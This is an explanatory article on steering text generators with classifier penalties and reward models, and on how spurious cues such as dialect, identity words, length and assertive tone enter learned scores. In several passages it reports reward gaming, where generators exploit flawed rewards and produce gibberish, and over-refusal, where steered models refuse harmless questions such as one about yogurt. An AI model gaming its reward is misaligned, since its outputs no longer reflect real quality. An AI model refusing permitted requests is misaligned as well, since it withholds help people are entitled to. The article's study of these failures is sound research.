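# Steering generated text with classifier penalties and rewards, and the spurious cues they inherit from training data

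## Scores, penalties and rewards: the basic parts

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It reproduces the habits of the text it was trained on, including rude and gloomy ones, so developers often steer it toward a quality they want more of, such as politeness, cheerfulness or helpfulness. Nobody has a formula for these qualities, so developers usually train a second model to give each text a number, called a learned score, for how much of the quality it has. They then adjust the language model until its texts get better scores.

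A learned score picks up whatever regularities its training examples contain, wanted or unwanted. If most of the polite examples are in one dialect, text in that dialect scores higher, and a generator steered by the score uses the dialect more. If most of the preferred answers are long, longer answers score higher, and the generator writes longer ones.

### Predicting the next word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it:

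P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that real text gets a high probability. It does this by reducing the language-modeling loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, summed over the text.

In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a language model a seven-word opening. One result began "My friend is a baker, and we're getting together to bake cookies." From the same opening, the model also produced a line about a cake made from scratch and a fragment of web-page text, "were taking our Read more". Each continuation has some probability, and steering means shifting those probabilities.

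### Attribute classifiers

An attribute classifier takes a text and outputs a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates whether the text has some property. It learns to do this from texts labeled by people or another program. In the simplest design, every word has a weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of the words in the text and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A sentiment classifier like this might give "bake" a weight near zero and "sucks" a strongly negative one, so the cookie sentence would score well enough without its ending and worse with it. Neural classifiers also take word order and context into account, but they have the same kind of input and output.

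The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. It also lists other attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity, each with its own score. The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

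Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalized Perspective scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a mix unlike that of any ordinary forum, and that researchers chose different cut-offs in different studies. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object to a comment, nor does it measure how bad the comment is. The classifier also receives only the text, with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. The normalization probably matters less for steering than for measurement. Steering pushes a generator toward wording that lowers its toxicity score, and the same changes in wording can lower the score whether or not 0.8 is an accurate probability.

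### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Some qualities, such as helpfulness, are hard to rate on a scale. Two people may score the same two answers quite differently yet agree on which is better. A reward model learns from such comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, the answer a judge chose and the answer the judge rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number.

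To connect the numbers with the choices, developers use a formula from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%. A score difference of 1 means a predicted 73% preference, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

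Suppose a judge prefers the cookie continuation to "were taking our Read more". If the reward model scored the cookie continuation 1.4 and the other 0.4, it gave the judge's choice a probability of 73%. The loss for this pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.31. Training changes the parameters to widen the gap in favor of the chosen answer, and a pair has less effect on them once that gap is wide.

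The formula uses only the difference between scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a high reward only ranks an answer above the alternatives, which may all be poor. The data also record which answer was chosen but not why. If the chosen answer was both clearer and longer, the reward model can lower the loss just as well by scoring length as by scoring clarity.

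### Three places where a score can enter

Both kinds of model produce a learned score, and a developer can apply either kind to the generator at different moments. The score's contribution, in whatever form, is the steering signal.

**In the training loss.** Huang and colleagues wanted a model's text to be equally cheerful whether the friend in the opening is a baker or an accountant. They continued training the model on a sum of two terms:

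L = L_LM + λ · L_fairness

The first term is the ordinary language-modeling loss. In one version of the method, the second term passes the model's internal states for an opening and for an altered copy of it through a sentiment classifier, and measures the difference between the results. The number λ sets the steering strength. At zero the classifier has no influence, and at high values the model fits real text less closely in order to reduce the classifier penalty. Other losses of this form penalize a bad score directly instead of a difference between two scores.

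**In the choice of words.** Here the generator's parameters stay as they are, and the score alters the probabilities at the moment of writing. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, state the rule that many such methods approximate:

P(next word | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(next word | text so far) · P(attribute | text so far and next word)

In an invented example, a language model gives "argue" a probability of 0.03 and "laugh" 0.02 as the next word after "My friend is a baker, and we". The chance that the finished text will be positive is 0.3 after "argue" and 0.9 after "laugh". Multiplying each word's probability by this chance gives 0.009 for "argue" and 0.018 for "laugh", so "laugh" is now twice as likely as "argue".

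The second factor is hard to compute because the classifier scores whole texts, and only eight words exist so far. Strictly, one would have to average its score over every possible continuation, including those that begin with cookies and end as complaints, but there are far too many. Some methods train a classifier on unfinished texts, and others sample a few continuations and score those. Weng and colleagues instead approximate the generator with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model for which a computer can calculate the average exactly if the classifier is also simple. The literature uses the word "classifier" loosely, and *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, applies it to any scorer, including reward models. A cruder related method, best-of-N, does not change how the generator chooses words. It generates N complete texts and keeps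 the one with the highest learned score.

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a complete answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The slightly changed generator then writes again. An attribute classifier can serve as the reward model, with its probability of "not toxic" as the reward. Unlike guidance during generation, this training changes the generator itself, and after many rounds its texts may be quite unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) treats this shift as a possible source of errors in the reward.

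### Regularizers and reward penalties

A regularizer is a term that a developer adds to a training objective to discourage some outcome. Many regularizers don't depend on a learned score, but L_fairness above does because it contains a sentiment classifier.

The most common of these in reinforcement learning is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the steered model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, which is the generator before steering. It is large when the steered model often writes something that the reference model would almost never have written. If steering makes the cookie continuation ten times as probable, that text adds the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, to the penalty. A text that has become less probable subtracts from it, but the average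 over everything the steered model writes is never below zero, and it is zero when the two models agree.

Lambert gives the general form as the reward model's score minus λ times the regularizer, and calls the KL version the most popular as of 2026. Developers want this penalty because a generator optimized for the score alone can end up repeating itself, switching languages or writing nonsense. In the full KL-regularized objective, the penalty's strength is usually written as β, so the steering strength is 1/β, and a weaker penalty gives the learned score more influence.

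A length penalty is simpler still. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every word beyond some limit, so the program only has to count words.

Huang and colleagues built two regularizers for the same purpose, one that uses a classifier and one that doesn't. Their sentiment regularizer compares the baker and accountant openings after a classifier has processed them. Their embedding regularizer compares the model's internal states directly, so it cannot inherit a classifier's mistakes, but it discourages every difference between the two openings, including accurate ones such as the baker's connection to baking. The sentiment regularizer can in principle leave such differences alone, but the researchers note that its quality depends on the classifier's.

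A reward penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward when a text has an unwanted feature. The term overlaps with "regularizer", and the field uses the two inconsistently. A length penalty in reinforcement learning is both. A deduction for toxic wording is a reward penalty that depends on a learned score. Implementations often subtract the KL penalty from the reward too, but its size depends on distance from the reference model, whatever features the text has.

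Errors are easier to trace if you know whether a penalty or reward includes a learned score. If a toxicity classifier reacts to the wrong words, a penalty based on its score passes the mistake on to the generator. A KL penalty cannot pass on a classifier's mistakes, but it keeps the generator close to a reference model that may have flaws of its own.

### Spurious cues and the chain from labels to text

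A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a word-weight classifier fitted to film reviews, in which "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive weights, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". By the paper's test, a word is a genuine cue if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help decide the label. "Enjoyable" passes, but "spielberg" fails because bad reviews of his films also contain his name. If this classifier guided text generation, a sentence about getting together for a Spielberg film would score higher than one about getting together for cookies, though neither plan is more cheerful.

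The line between genuine and spurious cues is not always clear. According to *CausalSent* (2025), reviews on the film site IMDB that contain the word "love" have an 18.4% higher chance of being positive. "Love" does express sentiment, but a classifier that relies on it too heavily will misjudge a review whose writer had hoped to love the film. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts "Titanic", a title that is associated with positive reviews but doesn't make them positive, with "not", a word that human readers also need to judge the sentiment correctly. Removing every trace of "Titanic" from a classifier's evidence does no harm, but removing "not" would break the classifier.

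The path from training data to generated text has five links: texts, labels, learned score, steering signal and generated text. Pang and colleagues illustrate all five with an imaginary case from machine translation. Someone collects translations (the texts), and experts rate them correctly (the labels). By chance, every collected translation that contains "united nations" is a good one. A reward model fitted to the ratings therefore gives the phrase a high score, reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward, and the translation program ends up putting "united nations" into almost everything, surrounded by gibberish.

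The usual check might not have caught the problem. Developers test a learned score on audit data, a fixed set of texts with known labels. These texts usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so they contain the same spurious cue. In one experiment by Pang and colleagues, a reward function that was right on 99.3% of its test examples still produced a generator whose output was mostly wrong.

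The same score is sometimes used at more than one stage. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, and found 29 in which researchers used it to filter training text for language models and 61 in which they used it to evaluate such models. When one classifier both filters a model's training text and evaluates the model, errors it made in filtering can raise the model's evaluation score.

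## How training data puts spurious cues into a learned score

A learned score picks up spurious cues from its training examples, either because the labels are wrong in a patterned way or because the labels are right but the collection of texts is lopsided. Random labeling mistakes do less harm than patterned ones. If annotators mislabel one comment in ten whatever its wording, the classifier's scores mostly become less sharp, but if the mislabeled comments share a feature, the classifier learns to associate that feature with the wrong label.

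### Annotators who misread a dialect

The best-documented case concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect that many African Americans use in at least some settings. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers. They used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in AAE. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in another of about 100,000.

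The AAE tweets in these collections might really have been ruder, so the correlations alone don't prove that annotators made mistakes. To test this, the researchers had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets under different instructions. With no information about dialect, workers marked AAE tweets as possibly offensive to someone in 42.5% of ratings. Telling workers the tweet's likely dialect lowered this to 33.1%, and asking them to consider the author's likely race lowered it to 30.1%. The tweets were the same, so some of the original flags came from missing context. The researchers note that some workers may also have flagged fewer tweets to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the drop probably doesn't show exactly how many flags were mistaken.

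Labels also depend on who does the labeling. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, and those with more conservative views tended to rate AAE as more toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of such research, adds that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Fifteen posts is a small sample, but the result means that two teams labeling the same texts could end up with different classifiers.

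Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the 25,000 tweets wrongly called 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, against 9.0% of those in the comparison dialect, which the researchers call white-aligned English. On a separate set of tweets, it gave those in AAE an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. This second comparison assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found higher rates of predicted abuse for AAE in all five, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*.

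### How a labeling mistake becomes a weight

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 5% of comments are toxic both in AAE and in mainstream American English. Annotators catch every toxic comment, but they also flag 10% of the harmless AAE comments. The share of comments with a toxic label is then

AAE: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, or 14.5%

Mainstream: 0.05, or 5%

Classifiers usually work with odds, the probability of a label divided by the probability of its absence. The odds of a toxic label are 0.145 / 0.855 = 0.170 for AAE and 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 for mainstream English. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.2. The true odds ratio is 1, because dialect is unrelated to toxicity here.

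A word-weight classifier adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale, so it learns to add about 1.17, the natural logarithm of 3.2, when a comment is in AAE. A comment whose other features suggest a 20% chance of toxicity would get about 45% if it were in AAE. The classifier doesn't need dialect labels to do this, because the extra weight can be spread across the spellings and words typical of AAE.

In this example, 95 of every 145 flagged AAE comments are harmless, even though the annotators are right about more than 90% of AAE comments. This happens because harmless comments are much more common than toxic ones.

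### Correct labels on a lopsided sample

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even with perfect annotations, a classifier may learn to link African American English (AAE) with abuse if the two occur together unusually often in the sample. This kind of skew in the selection of texts is called sampling bias, while systematic mistakes in the labels are called annotation bias.

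Identity words show sampling bias most clearly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If about the same share of comments were toxic in the training set as in their test set (9.6%), then more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. People do use the word as an insult, so every one of those labels could be right, but the classifier would still learn that the word is evidence of toxicity. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score.

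Wikipedia's discussion pages contain few ordinary sentences in which people describe themselves, so the classifier's training data had little to offset the insults. The same research found that toxic comments tended to be shorter, which gave the classifier another cue unrelated to rudeness.

Both kinds of bias can be present at once. Sap and colleagues examined 25,000 tweets from a search that started with 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, and annotators labeled 77% of the tweets "offensive". Such a search finds many tweets containing words that sound insulting to outsiders but are ordinary among friends, and annotators who don't know the dialect mislabel some of them. Relabeling the tweets would correct those mistakes but wouldn't remove the bias introduced by the search.

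### Assertive wording that passes for accuracy

Reward models have a related problem, because the people who compare answers cannot easily check everything in them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. They told the models to make some answers cautious and others authoritative, but didn't show these instructions to the crowdworkers who marked errors in the answers. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

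| Instruction to the language model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, even though their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had the most. The researchers' own checks were not neutral, since the researchers knew what they were testing, and 300 answers spread over five kinds of instruction leave only a few dozen in each group. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to blame on a small sample.

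Hosking and colleagues also had a separate group rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Those ratings had a 0.68 correlation with how assertive the answers seemed. The researchers acknowledge that the influence could run either way, since a good answer may sound more assured. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did. A reward model fitted to ratings like these can predict them quite well from tone.

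Raters who score several qualities separately can still let their judgment of one affect another. To check whether crowdworkers were paying attention, researchers in one study sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly called these answers irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them. Apparently a bad overall impression affected their judgment of the details.

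### Kinds of text that the data lack

A classifier can learn a distinction only if its training data contain examples on both sides of it. Dixon and colleagues partly explain their identity-word problem this way. Their neural network could use context, but its training data had too few harmless comments about gay people, so training didn't penalize it for ignoring context.

Refusals may be another example of this problem. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. When harmlessness counted heavily in the reward, the steered models refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and the reward model gave those refusals high scores. A different reward model that was not used in training penalized them. This could happen if nearly all the harmlessness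 comparisons involve dangerous requests, because refusing would then nearly always be the better answer, and the data would contain little evidence about when it is the worse one.

Gaps in training data can also make a score too lenient. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective API gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The training data plausibly had too few examples of Hindi abuse, but Jigsaw has not documented its data and annotators well enough for outsiders to confirm this. Penalizing a generator with such a score would do little to steer it away from the Hindi insult.

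### Labels from behavior and from other models

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so developers often use labels that already exist. Forum upvotes are free to collect, but they depend on how many people saw the post and whether they agreed with it. Shares and replies can be worse labels. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Twitter in which hostility toward the opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares, and other research in which toxic Twitter conversations had larger reply trees. A reward model trained to predict shares would probably learn to favor hostility.

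OpenAI has used thumbs-up clicks in training ChatGPT. These clicks come from the person who asked the question, who knows what they wanted better than a hired rater would. But only a minority of users click, and a click records their satisfaction at that moment. It can't reflect errors they don't notice. Training on clicks may also reward answers for agreeing with the user.

IMDB film reviews come with the reviewer's star rating, which researchers convert into a positive or negative label. Reviewers often repeat the rating in the text. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) uses "8/10" as an example. This is a borderline cue, like the word "love", because it helps a classifier with an ambiguous review but misleads it when the rest of the review is negative.

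Developers also take labels from another model. Perspective API has supplied training labels for DExperts, a method for steering generators away from toxicity. Such labels contain the API's mistakes. They also depend on when the researcher requested them, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without publicly recording the change. Hartmann and colleagues report that another team later rescored the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

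The API's labels are also broader than its published definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude remark that would drive nobody away could therefore be labeled toxic.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, cites earlier evidence that language models favor their own output when they judge answers. A reward model trained on such judgments could learn to treat the judge's style as a sign of quality.

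### Why held-out accuracy misses the cue

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on labeled texts held out of training. This reveals when the classifier has only memorized individual examples, but not when it relies on a spurious cue that the held-out texts share with the training texts.

Of 1,000 AAE comments in the held-out data, 50 are toxic, and the invented annotators have wrongly flagged another 95. A perfect classifier would flag only the 50 toxic comments and disagree with the labels on the other 95, so its measured accuracy would be 90.5%, while a classifier that reproduced the annotators' mistakes exactly would get 100%. No real classifier would reach 100%, because some mistakes are unpredictable, but learning the mistakes that are predictable from the text raises measured accuracy.

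Something similar happened with the tweets. The classifier that wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets had an accuracy of 94.3% on AAE, higher than its 87.5% on white-aligned English. Both figures can be true only if inoffensive tweets made up at most about 12% of the AAE test examples. On such a test, a classifier can label nearly every AAE tweet offensive and still have high accuracy.

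A lopsided sample is just as hard to detect. Dixon and colleagues measured their classifier by AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. On ordinary held-out comments, the original classifier reached 0.960, and a version retrained with extra harmless sentences containing the overrepresented identity words reached 0.959. But on 77,000 artificial sentences made from templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", retraining raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.960, and the rate at which harmless sentences were flagged varied 29% less between identity words.

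Testing each group separately isn't enough either. Dixon and colleagues constructed a case in which a classifier gives higher scores to every comment containing "short", toxic or not. Within that group, it still ranks toxic comments above harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The problem shows up only when the groups are mixed, which lowers the AUC to 0.79.

These tests depend on reliable test labels, an assumption that *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) states openly. The paper applied a larger set of bias measures to nearly 2 million human-labeled comments. If the people who labeled the test comments misread a dialect in the same way as those who labeled the training comments, the measures will miss the mistake. The same problem arises when models are trained on Perspective API's labels and then graded by Perspective API, which is common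 according to Hartmann and colleagues.

### Why many reward functions fit the same preferences

Suppose that in every training pair, the answer the judge chose is one unit clearer than the other and also 100 words longer. Consider reward functions of the form

r = a × clarity + b × length in hundreds of words

Any a and b that add up to 1 give each chosen answer a lead of 1, so all such functions assign the judge's choice the same 73% probability and have the same loss. One of these functions counts only clarity and another only length. If a clear answer is compared with a muddled one that is 100 words longer, the clarity function gives the clear answer a 73% chance of winning, and the length function gives it 27%. Only pairs in which the clearer answer isn't also the longer one can distinguish the two functions, so adding a million more pairs of the original kind wouldn't help.

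Statisticians call this underspecification. A milder form comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, whose predictions stay the same when a constant is added to every score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't matter when a single reward model ranks answers to one prompt, but it makes scores from different reward models hard to combine.

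Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models trained on the same data can differ. They trained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. From each copy they trained five reward models on the same human preferences. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of the largest size had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

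Reward models from other copies gave the chosen summaries clearly lower scores than reward models from the same copy did, so the models were not just choosing differently among summaries they all rated about equally. Using larger models did not eliminate the difference. The preference data evidently did not fully determine the reward function, and the rest depended on chance differences in the earlier training.

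Pretraining can give a learned score a consistent slant as well as accidental cues, so a cue need not come from the preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The same tilt appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models. One-word answers are an artificial test, and the differences across the ten models were of medium size.

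Style can carry over into a learned score in the same way. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models ranked the output of their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained among models trained on the same preference dataset, though the dataset mattered too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes measuring this by the correlation between an answer's reward and how much more probable the answer is under one language model than under others.

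A learned score can have high test accuracy and still rely on spurious cues. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), some learned rewards reached 99.5% test accuracy, but policies trained on them with reinforcement learning behaved poorly.

### What reward models memorize

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova looked for the cues that reward models pick up from two real preference datasets. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs of answers from 21 language models. Users compared an average of 3.75 answers in the first turn of each conversation and two answers from a single model in later turns. COMMUNITY has about 137,000 pairs, and both answers in a pair come from the same model.

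The researchers trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of each dataset, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 and missing from the other five. For each pair they calculated

memorization = average probability of the right choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not

If the reward models give the user's choice a 95% probability after training on the pair and 40% without it, memorization is 0.55. A high value means the reward models could not have predicted this preference from the rest of the data and had to learn it as an exception. The researchers then used 84 automatically annotated features of the answers, and the datasets' records about users and models, to work out which pairs had high values.

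In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote each answer was among the strongest predictors. The reward models were never given the models' names, but they learned to recognize each model's style and favored the models that users generally liked. This is a sensible heuristic because better models write better answers on average. It fails when a usually weaker model gives the better answer, and the reward models had to memorize those pairs.

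In COMMUNITY, which had no such differences between models, how users were recruited mattered more. The reward models did much worse on unseen preferences from users with at most a secondary education. These users didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to bring in more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models were memorizing a trait of this group through its prompts and choices. But these users may have wanted different things from an answer, in which case part of the apparent artifact is a real preference that the rest of the data didn't cover.

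Length had much the same effect as model identity. On unseen pairs, the reward models favored the longer or more complex answer, and they got the exceptions right mainly by memorizing them. The most heavily memorized pairs in PRISM included some whose chosen answer was a single word. The reward models also favored compliance by default and memorized the cases in which users preferred a refusal.

Much of the reward models' memorization also occurs on easy pairs, where the user strongly preferred one answer. Widening the score gap between the two answers lowers the training loss but does little to help the model judge pairs where the preference is slight.

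The researchers stress that all of these findings are associations. They did not alter any feature inside the reward models to see what would change. They also held out each pair only five times, so the individual estimates are noisy. The main experiments used a small language model with about a billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiments with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

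Verhoeven and colleagues recommend test sets made up of entire groups of users or all the answers from particular language models, held out from training. A random split puts the same people and writing styles in both the training and test sets, so recognizing them raises a reward model's test score. They point to *RewardBench 2*, where accuracy fell markedly after its makers removed prompts that resembled those in common training sets.

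## Classifier penalties in the training loss: the case of sentiment

The baker and accountant experiment by Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is an early case in which one can trace a classifier penalty from the labels to the finished text. The researchers first had GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, continue "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times, then did the same with "an accountant" in place of "a baker". Google's commercial sentiment analyzer rated the baker continuations more positive. The researchers then trained their own language models with the fairness penalty described earlier.

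Huang and colleagues set the same goal for first names and for countries, but it is less obviously right for countries, since news about a country at war is gloomy for good reason. The ten countries on their list, including Syria, Libya, Denmark and Iceland, were among those whose names led to the most positive or most negative text. They don't try to settle which differences are unfair. Their method takes a list of words that should make no difference, and they suggest that laws or regulators might define the list.

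### Measuring the gap between two prompts

A counterfactual prompt is a copy of a prompt with only the sensitive word changed, such as from "baker" to "accountant". Many texts are generated from each prompt, so each has a distribution of sentiment scores.

Comparing the two averages can miss a difference. If every accountant text scored 0.5, while half the baker texts scored 0 and half scored 1, the averages would be equal. Counting the texts above some cut-off has another weakness, because the answer depends on the cut-off. Huang and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages over all cut-offs:

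W₁ = average, over cut-offs τ from 0 to 1, of | share of baker texts above τ − share of accountant texts above τ |

If both sets have the same number of texts, there is an easier way to calculate it: sort each set, pair the lowest score with the lowest, the next with the next, and average the differences. Here is an invented example with four texts per prompt:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
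|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Accountant | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The distance is the average of the last row, 0.15. With a single cut-off of 0.55, half of each set would count as positive, so there would be no gap. With a cut-off of 0.4, 75% of one set and 50% of the other would count as positive. For GPT-2's real baker and accountant texts, the distance was 0.13. The idea of matching whole distributions, so that fairness doesn't depend on one cut-off, comes from *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019).

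To get an overall figure, the researchers wrote ten sentence openings, filled each with 29 occupations in turn, and averaged the distance over all 406 pairs of occupations. They call this figure individual fairness, and lower is better. A second figure, group fairness, compares the texts for each occupation with the texts for all occupations pooled.

### Two versions of the fairness loss

Huang and colleagues use the model's hidden states to compute the second term of the loss given earlier, L = L_LM + λ · L_fairness. Hidden states are lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads a text, and its probabilities for the next words depend on them. The Wasserstein distance would be the natural choice for this term, but the generator would have to write a large batch of texts for every prompt at every training step, which would take far too much computation. The researchers instead take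 a training text up to the sensitive word, make a copy with that word replaced, and compare the hidden states h and h̃ that the two versions produce.

The embedding regularizer averages the last two layers of the network and takes the cosine distance between the two versions:

d(h, h̃) = 1 − (h · h̃) / (‖h‖ ‖h̃‖)

This measure is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The researchers chose the last layers because these carry more of the meaning and because averaging over many layers made the difference too small to be useful.

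The sentiment regularizer first passes both hidden states through a sentiment classifier f:

L_fairness = d(f(h), f(h̃))

Cosine distance ignores size, so it would always be zero between two single positive numbers. The classifier's output therefore has to be a list of numbers, such as the activations of one of its hidden layers. Ideally, the list retains the information about sentiment and nothing else.

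### From Google's labels to the penalty

In the first of three training steps, the researchers trained two ordinary language models, one with 708 million parameters on 14.6 million English news articles (WMT-19) and one with 257 million parameters on about 28,500 Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103).

Next they needed a sentiment classifier, but nobody had labeled these articles for sentiment. They ran the text through Google's analyzer, which scores sentences from −1 to 1, and kept only those above 0.7 or below −0.7. That left about 29 million news sentences and 370,000 from Wikipedia. They then trained a small network to tell the positive sentences from the negative ones using the language model's hidden states. Its accuracy was almost 99%, but this only measures agreement with Google's analyzer on clear cases, because the test sentences were selected and labeled in the same way.

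In the last step, the researchers froze the classifier and continued training the language model with the fairness loss added. They trained it on texts that contained a listed word, for a tenth as many steps as before.

The penalty applies at the sensitive word. After "My friend is a baker", the text has expressed no feeling, but the classifier was trained only on sentences with strong feeling. Any difference it detects at this point must come from the word's effect on the language model's predictions, which the researchers wanted to remove, or from the classifier's own associations with bakers. Those associations are a spurious cue, and the sentence contains little else to outweigh them.

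### What the penalty did to the text

Measured bias fell with both regularizers, and usually fell further as λ rose. To see what this cost, the researchers tracked three other figures. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Semantic similarity is the share of continuations that a separate program rated as sufficiently close in meaning to the prompt. They also counted how many continuations mentioned the sensitive word. These are the results for occupations in the news model:

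| Training | Perplexity | Semantically similar to the prompt | Mention the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness loss | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Embedding, λ = 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Embedding, λ = 10 | 17.8 | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Embedding, λ = 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Sentiment, λ = 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment, λ = 100 | 17.7 | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| Sentiment, λ = 1000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

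With the sentiment regularizer at λ = 1000, perplexity is the same as without any penalty, but semantic similarity drops from 17.9% to 8.4%. In the Wikipedia model, mentions of the occupation fall from 24.3% to 2.0%. Perplexity doesn't reflect this drop, probably because very few words in a real article depend on somebody's occupation. Even on articles that contained a listed word, perplexity only went from 18.0 to 17.9, so a developer who checked only perplexity and bias would have found nothing wrong with this model.

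Text that ignores the occupation in the prompt is perfectly fair by the Wasserstein measure, and regularization can lead a model to produce such text. An embedding-regularized model at λ = 1000 was given one sentence about a new job as a sheriff and another about a new job as a designer, and it began both continuations with "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart".

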